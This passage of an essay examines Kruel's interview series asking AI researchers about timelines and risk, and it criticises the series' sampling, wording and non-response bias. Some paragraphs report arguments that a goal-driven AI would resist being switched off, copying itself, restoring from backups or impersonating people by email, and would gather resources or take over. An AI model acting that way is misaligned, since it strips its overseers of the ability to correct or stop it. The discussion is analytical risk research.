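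A LessWrong reader replied that this indifference was the problem. SIAI used "unfriendly" to describe any machine that did not care about people, even if it wished them no harm. A machine whose only goal is to answer a hard question has a reason to acquire more computers, and people may be in the way. Another reader cited Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Kruel thought the paper assumed its conclusion by starting from a machine that takes every goal to its logical extreme.

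Ozkural agreed with the readers about autonomous machines, writing that one designed to learn as much as possible about the world might take over the solar system and then keep expanding. But he saw no need to build one, because scientists could use an ordinary computer that solved problems on demand, with no goals and no body. Orseau also thought a system that only answered questions would be safest, but that if it could not ask any, it could not learn on its own and might never become very clever. A reader added that people are too slow to approve every step a machine takes.

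Hayes's argument works best for a machine that only answers questions. It has little bearing on one that acts on its answers, and the builders would have a commercial reason to let it act.

Uther proposed an off switch, which he said was not hard to build. If somebody created a machine that hunted people, he expected everyone else to destroy it quickly. He thought "Sorcerer's Apprentice" accidents, in which a machine carries out its instructions too literally, were more likely, but they worried him less because such a machine is generally not trying to hurt anyone. Anderson thought that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest model.

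Anderson's picture makes sense if AI improves gradually, so that last year's model is nearly as good as this year's. Her answers are consistent, since she gave rapid self-improvement no chance. If AI leapt ahead within days, as Nilsson expected, last year's model might be useless. Orseau pointed out that a machine could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in anyone's name. A machine with a goal would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards.

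Gacs raised a different problem, that people might not want to use the switch. He said they hand decisions to machines a little at a time because it gives them an advantage over competitors. He illustrated this with a story he had thought up almost forty years earlier, in which the Soviet Union and the United States go to war and ask their computers what to do. The Soviet computer recommends dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American computer recommends the Pentagon. The Americans ignore the advice. The Soviets follow it and win, because it was correct, and from then on the machines rule.

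### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Kruel's question about provably friendly AI drew some of the most scornful answers. Wang asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had been required to prove aeroplanes safe before building one, or if parents had to prove that their children would be ethical. He thought an AI's behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it. Hall compared requiring such a proof to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Leo Pape, who worked in Schmidhuber's group, said that nobody could prove such things about even the simplest machines, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could.

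One LessWrong reader thought a better comparison would be testing whether someone was a sociopath. This reader would not worry much about an AI that occasionally lied or stole if it felt something like remorse. Wang's example is also disanalogous because engineers can study the wreckage of a plane crash and build a safer plane, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

Demski said the aim was to reduce risk, which might not require proof, and Orseau suggested aiming for a tiny probability of failure. This would answer Wang and Hall, who objected to the demand for certainty, but it wouldn't solve the problem Legg raised, that nobody could make AGI safe without knowing how it would work. A reader replied that researchers could study a class of designs and check that it was safe before they built anything.

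Schmidhuber thought the effort was "doomed" because he expected many users to give self-improving AI goals that conflicted with those of humans once somebody published a working recipe for it. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that the AIs would then compete for resources and the survivors would decide which values were good. He rated the risk of extinction "Low for the next few months", an answer that doesn't cover later years.

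Schmidhuber thought rapid self-improvement was likely in the next few decades, partly because of his own work on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is useful. One reader saw a contradiction, because if a machine could become massively superhuman within hours, the first one should win before any competitors appeared. Another replied that the world is large and that a machine without a body could run into many practical obstacles. A third was shocked that Schmidhuber did not conclude that nobody should publish the recipe for such a machine. Yudkowsky had raised the same issue with Demski.

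### How worried people should have been

Kruel also asked how awareness of the risks compared with the ideal level. Finin thought it was about right. Bentley, Hayes and Pape thought people exaggerated the danger, and Pape blamed films and scientists who oversold their work. Nilsson, Plaisted and Loveland wanted more awareness, though Loveland was thinking mainly of unemployment. He expected each recession to leave more people permanently out of work as automation advanced.

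Nuclear weapons, disease and global warming worried many respondents more than AI did. Some LessWrong readers complained that these experts were confusing terrible events with extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But the experts' answers could also reflect different values. One reader of the Schmidhuber interview said he was only about twenty times more concerned about a risk that might kill everyone than about one that might kill a tenth of humanity. Someone with those priorities would worry more about the smaller catastrophe if it were more than twenty times as likely as extinction.

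Legg thought awareness of the risks was too low, but he was wary of it rising. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic", which could set off an arms race. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but thought that money alone might make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

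## Refusals, wording and other weaknesses of the method

Some researchers answered Kruel's email but would not discuss the subject in public. At the end of the first group post, he printed eleven of their replies without names, explaining that these people had either not answered the questions or not wanted their answers published.

Three of the eleven said they lacked the expertise. One was "a roboticist and not a futurist", and another suggested a colleague. The third, who wrote that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming", strongly supported asking experts for probabilities, but only experts who knew the subject.

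Four researchers objected to the questions or the format. One found it too hard to qualify comments in an email interview, and a second said they could not answer meaningfully. A third thought nobody could usefully estimate a date for human-level AI, because the abilities would arrive one at a time and some already had. The fourth said it would take "a little essay" to say anything true, since AI had reached human level by some measures and was far from it by others. This researcher wrote that Kruel would surely get simple answers from some people but would probably "find them confusing or confused".

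Of the remaining four, one worked for a company whose policies did not allow participation, one was uncomfortable answering publicly, and one gave no reason. The fourth called speculation about AI a waste of time. They thought the field was stuck until someone like Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough, though AI might meanwhile get very good at predicting which films people want to watch.

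### Which way the refusals pushed the results

Non-response bias is the distortion that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. For an average, its size is

average of those who answered − average of everyone asked = (1 − r) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

where r is the response rate. Kruel never published the number of people he wrote to, so r is unknown. The eleven refusals all come from one post, and he went on sending emails after it. They also leave out everyone who, like Minsky, never replied. The few respondents who contacted Kruel first confuse matters further, because he had not asked them at all.

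The refusals probably made Kruel's median dates too early. None of the eleven who refused hinted at an early date, and the one waiting for a new Newton plainly expected a long wait. The 17 participants who answered Kruel but gave no full set of dates could have mattered more. If all 17 had given 50% dates later than everyone else's, the median of the 37 would be the second-latest of the twenty dates Kruel had, which is 2062 or later if the twenty include Finin and Littman. If all 17 had given earlier dates, the median would be the second-earliest, which is 2030 or earlier if the twenty include Legg and Wang. Both cases are extreme, but the median of 2035 could have risen by at least 27 years in the first and fallen by at most 23 or 24 in the second, since nobody would forecast a date already past.

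The refusals also affect how certain the group looks. Someone who thinks the date can't be estimated would, if pressed, probably give 10% and 90% dates very far apart. Kruel's medians for those two dates are only 45 years apart, but they come entirely from people willing to name years.

It is harder to guess which way refusals skewed the answers about the danger of AI. People who took the subject seriously had a reason to reply, and one told Kruel that the questions were extremely important and he would work out some answers. But irritation can also prompt a reply. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that after every robot demonstration somebody asked him whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He compared this to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife. He still answered Kruel and put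 the risk of extinction at almost nothing.

Kruel's choice of recipients introduced a separate bias. One LessWrong reader was not very afraid of the first group's research, but was afraid of Legg and Demski, who did strong technical work that could lead to AGI. Kruel asked who else the reader feared, so that he could contact them. This was a sensible way to warn people who might build something dangerous, but it sampled the profession poorly because AGI researchers tended to give early dates.

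Another reader made the opposite complaint, that experts on narrow AI had little authority on general AI. Kruel replied that nobody could know who would have the one important insight, and that the experts had students and colleagues who might hear about the risks from them. Those are good reasons to send the questions, but they do not make the answers more authoritative.

### Answering in front of an audience

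Some respondents had read earlier answers before sending their own, but there is no sign that anyone copied a forecast. Bentley gave no dates, and he might have agreed with Hayes anyway.

Even weak influence would make the answers less informative. If n answers vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. For twenty answers and a correlation of 0.1, that is 20 / 2.9, or about seven. Nobody knows the real correlation, and some of it would come from experts having read the same research, as in any survey.

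Respondents also had to answer under their own names, and readers' comments were often rude. One reader called Hayes "the most clueless of the bunch". Another praised Nilsson's "sanity level", and someone replied that Nilsson simply agreed with SIAI. A reader who defended Uther against a joke about compilers was sick of the "complete lack of charity" toward the people Kruel interviewed.

Some of the researchers saw the negative comments on the interviews. Their reactions that reached the thread under the second group post included "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot" and a remark that, given the comments, the writer might decide not to post anything. A reader asked Kruel to discourage negative comments in future unless they added something new.

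Readers were harshest toward researchers who dismissed the risk, so later researchers with similar opinions had more reason to stay silent. Three of the four respondents who took extinction most seriously, Dyer, Loveland and Ozkural, appeared in the fourth and last group post. Intimidation could explain this pattern, but so could chance or the change in the questions, and the same post includes Anderson's estimate of 0.00%.

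One reader suspected a distortion in the other direction, arguing that scientists talking to a journalist have to consider how their answers might be twisted, and so will say whatever leaves the public with the right belief, such as that nobody should panic and everybody should fund more research. The researcher who would talk more freely in a bar gives this suspicion some support. Anonymous answers would have reduced the problem, but Kruel's readers could not then have judged the people giving them.

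### One question, several events

Nilsson's substitute for human-level AI, the ability to do 80% of human jobs, was also ambiguous, as a reader noticed. The 80% could refer to kinds of job, in which case flossing horses' teeth counts as much as any other trade, even if only one person does it. Jobs could instead be weighted by the number of people doing them, but then the total changes as machines take over the work.

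Wang's reinterpretation is easier to miss. He took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, but doesn't necessarily have the same behaviour or abilities. His 2030 forecast is therefore partly about how the machine will work, and a system that outdid every mathematician using quite different principles might not count.

Littman's 10% date, 2050, was mostly a joke. He added that he expected P=NP in the same year. P=NP is the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and most computer scientists think it is false. When a reader remarked on his leap from 10% to 50% in only twelve years, Littman replied in the comments that he was "mostly being cheeky".

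Littman's date of 2050 was a joke based on a logic problem called 3-SAT. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps for a formula with n variables, and over the decades people had found algorithms that take cⁿ steps, with smaller and smaller values of c. Littman had once fitted a line to these values, and the line fell below 1 in 2050. A value below 1 would mean that longer formulas take fewer steps than shorter ones, and he put little trust in the graph. The joke did not affect Kruel's median 10% date of 2025, which would be the same for any late answer. But a reader who saw only the date could not have known that it was a joke.

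Uther gave no date because he could not tell what the question meant. He asked whether a human-level machine was one that could become as smart as a 20-year-old after 20 years of training, or one that had already completed that training.

### What critics said, and how Kruel replied

Under the second group post, a reader warned that the questions might mainly make researchers "less receptive to serious arguments or discussions about AI risk". Others in the thread credited the point to Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher. He thought the question about rapid self-modification was especially likely to make Kruel seem uninformed, and recommended condensing four others into something less loaded. Kruel later thanked him for help with a new version.

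Readers' suggestions could also be leading. Steve Rayhawk proposed asking respondents whether they knew the formal theories of optimal AI. He worried that many would picture only the machine-learning systems they worked on, which obviously could not redesign themselves, and he wanted the question to act as a "conceptual speed bump". Another reader hoped it would mark Kruel as an insider, but a third warned that even open-minded machine-learning researchers considered some of these theories silly. Rayhawk admitted that a scientific survey would have to vary such a question experimentally. Only Plaisted answered the question in the second group post, and he said that his research did not relate to it.

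A more serious objection came from a critic who said that, apart from Nilsson, the people in the second group seemed unaware of Omohundro's argument about the drives AIs would share, so their answers about friendliness and extinction would carry little information. Kruel replied that many respondents had heard of friendly AI and some had heard of SIAI. One had been surprised that no question mentioned paperclips, a reference to the LessWrong thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He also found it interesting to see how people interpreted an unfamiliar question.

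His reply works for one of his aims. Explaining the argument first would have skewed a measure of how aware researchers already were, but they had to know the argument to give a verdict on it. One reader suggested adding an explanation of why AI might be a threat, but another thought that busy experts would ignore an email that came with extra reading. Kruel could have served both aims by asking for an opinion, then supplying the argument and asking again, though this would have meant more work for the respondents.

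A reader also suggested making the question about safety work hypothetical: if people could build a self-improving AI in 100 years, how important would it be to make it safe first? Kruel objected that this would amount to asking people how much they valued their lives. His objection was reasonable, since the hypothetical assumes much of what the experts disputed. The same reader had a better idea, which was to ask separately how likely each scenario was and what would follow if it happened. This would have cleared up much of the confusion over answers like Nilsson's 0.01%.

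In another thread, critics questioned Kruel's grasp of the subject. One said he didn't understand SIAI's claims or the arguments linking them, and that he wrote to researchers in a style that looked "crankish". Another thought the emails were almost certainly doing more harm than good. Kruel guessed that he had read about 30 posts from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and AI, though he had written more than 80 posts on the forum himself.

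Kruel answered that he had never claimed to represent SIAI, that he had asked it for help with replies, and that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews among useful things volunteers could do. He also pointed to his score of more than 5,700 points from other users' votes. A reader with 18,000 points replied that such scores mostly measured how much a person wrote. Kruel's strongest argument was that nobody could ask many researchers about this topic without sounding "a bit wacky", and that the alternative was to take Yudkowsky's word for it.

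The critics were right about at least one claim. Kruel's question about self-modification still included a leap to superhuman intelligence within hours, and a reader of a later draft doubted that anyone believed this would happen. A researcher could reject that scenario without rejecting SIAI's. But other readers found the outside views refreshing and thought the questions had improved.

### The dispute on the wiki

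The argument spread to the series' page on the LessWrong wiki. An editor changed the opening sentence to describe the interviews as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". In the edit summary, the editor accused Kruel of taking "no care" over whether his questions would make respondents disdain the topic, though the summary's multiple negatives reverse its literal meaning. The next edit undid the change on the grounds that the community had been able to suggest improvements at any time.

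Kruel defended himself in LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, the discussion page attached to the entry, and called the questions "both neutral and to the point". He wrote that he had twice asked the community to refine them and had changed them both times, though he did not agree with every suggestion. The entry by XiXiDu now opens with a plain description and no verdict.

The record supports Kruel's claim that he took care. It is harder to agree that the questions were neutral, because phrases such as "badly done AI" and "provably friendly" came from one side of the debate. The second consultation also came after he had published the first two group posts, so it could not improve the questions that the seven people in those posts had answered.

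### What formal surveys do differently

The organisers of a formal survey decide in advance whom to ask, keep the wording fixed and report how many people answered. AI Impacts gives response rates for many of the surveys in its catalogue, but not for Kruel's.

| Survey | People asked | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | No fixed group | Unknown |
| Highly cited authors, 2013 | The top 100 AI researchers | 29% |
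| Greek Association for AI, 2013 | Members | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 15% |

These rates are low enough that non-response bias could be large. If the response rate is r and a share p of respondents hold some opinion, the share among everyone asked lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). At a response rate of 15%, an opinion held by half the respondents could be held by anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of the whole group. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, and organisers can check whether respondents resemble the others in age, field or citations. Kruel's readers can't make that check, because there is no list of the people who didn't answer.

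Organisers can also measure the effect of wording by assigning different versions of the questions at random, so that the groups should differ only by chance and in what they were asked. When Kruel changed his questions, he was also writing to different people, who could read more of the earlier answers. Nobody can tell which of these changes caused a difference between an early answer and a late one.

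Measuring the effect of wording does not remove it, because no statistical method can show which of the two answers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, fifty years apart, better expressed what the researchers believed. AI Impacts also notes that people who talk about human-level AI may disagree on whether it must cost no more than a human to run, or how closely it must resemble a person. At least three surveys use the abbreviation HLMI, but they define it differently, and it stands for "human-level machine intelligence" in some and "high-level machine intelligence" in others.

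A larger survey can check the results of a small one. In 2016, AI Impacts repeated Hanson's questions about past progress. A first look at the answers did not show timelines as long as his, but nobody had analysed them carefully.

Kruel's format had a clear advantage over a form with three boxes for dates, because respondents could explain their answers. Nilsson said that he was answering a different question, Wang explained what he meant by "as good as humans", and Littman admitted his joke in the public comments. On a form, all three answers would have looked like ordinary forecasts. People who refused to give a number could also explain why, and some of their reasons apply to every survey that asks for a date.

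Later researchers have continued to use long answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but McLean found more opposition to such views than expected. In an interview of this kind, Uther could have asked which machine Kruel meant before giving a date.
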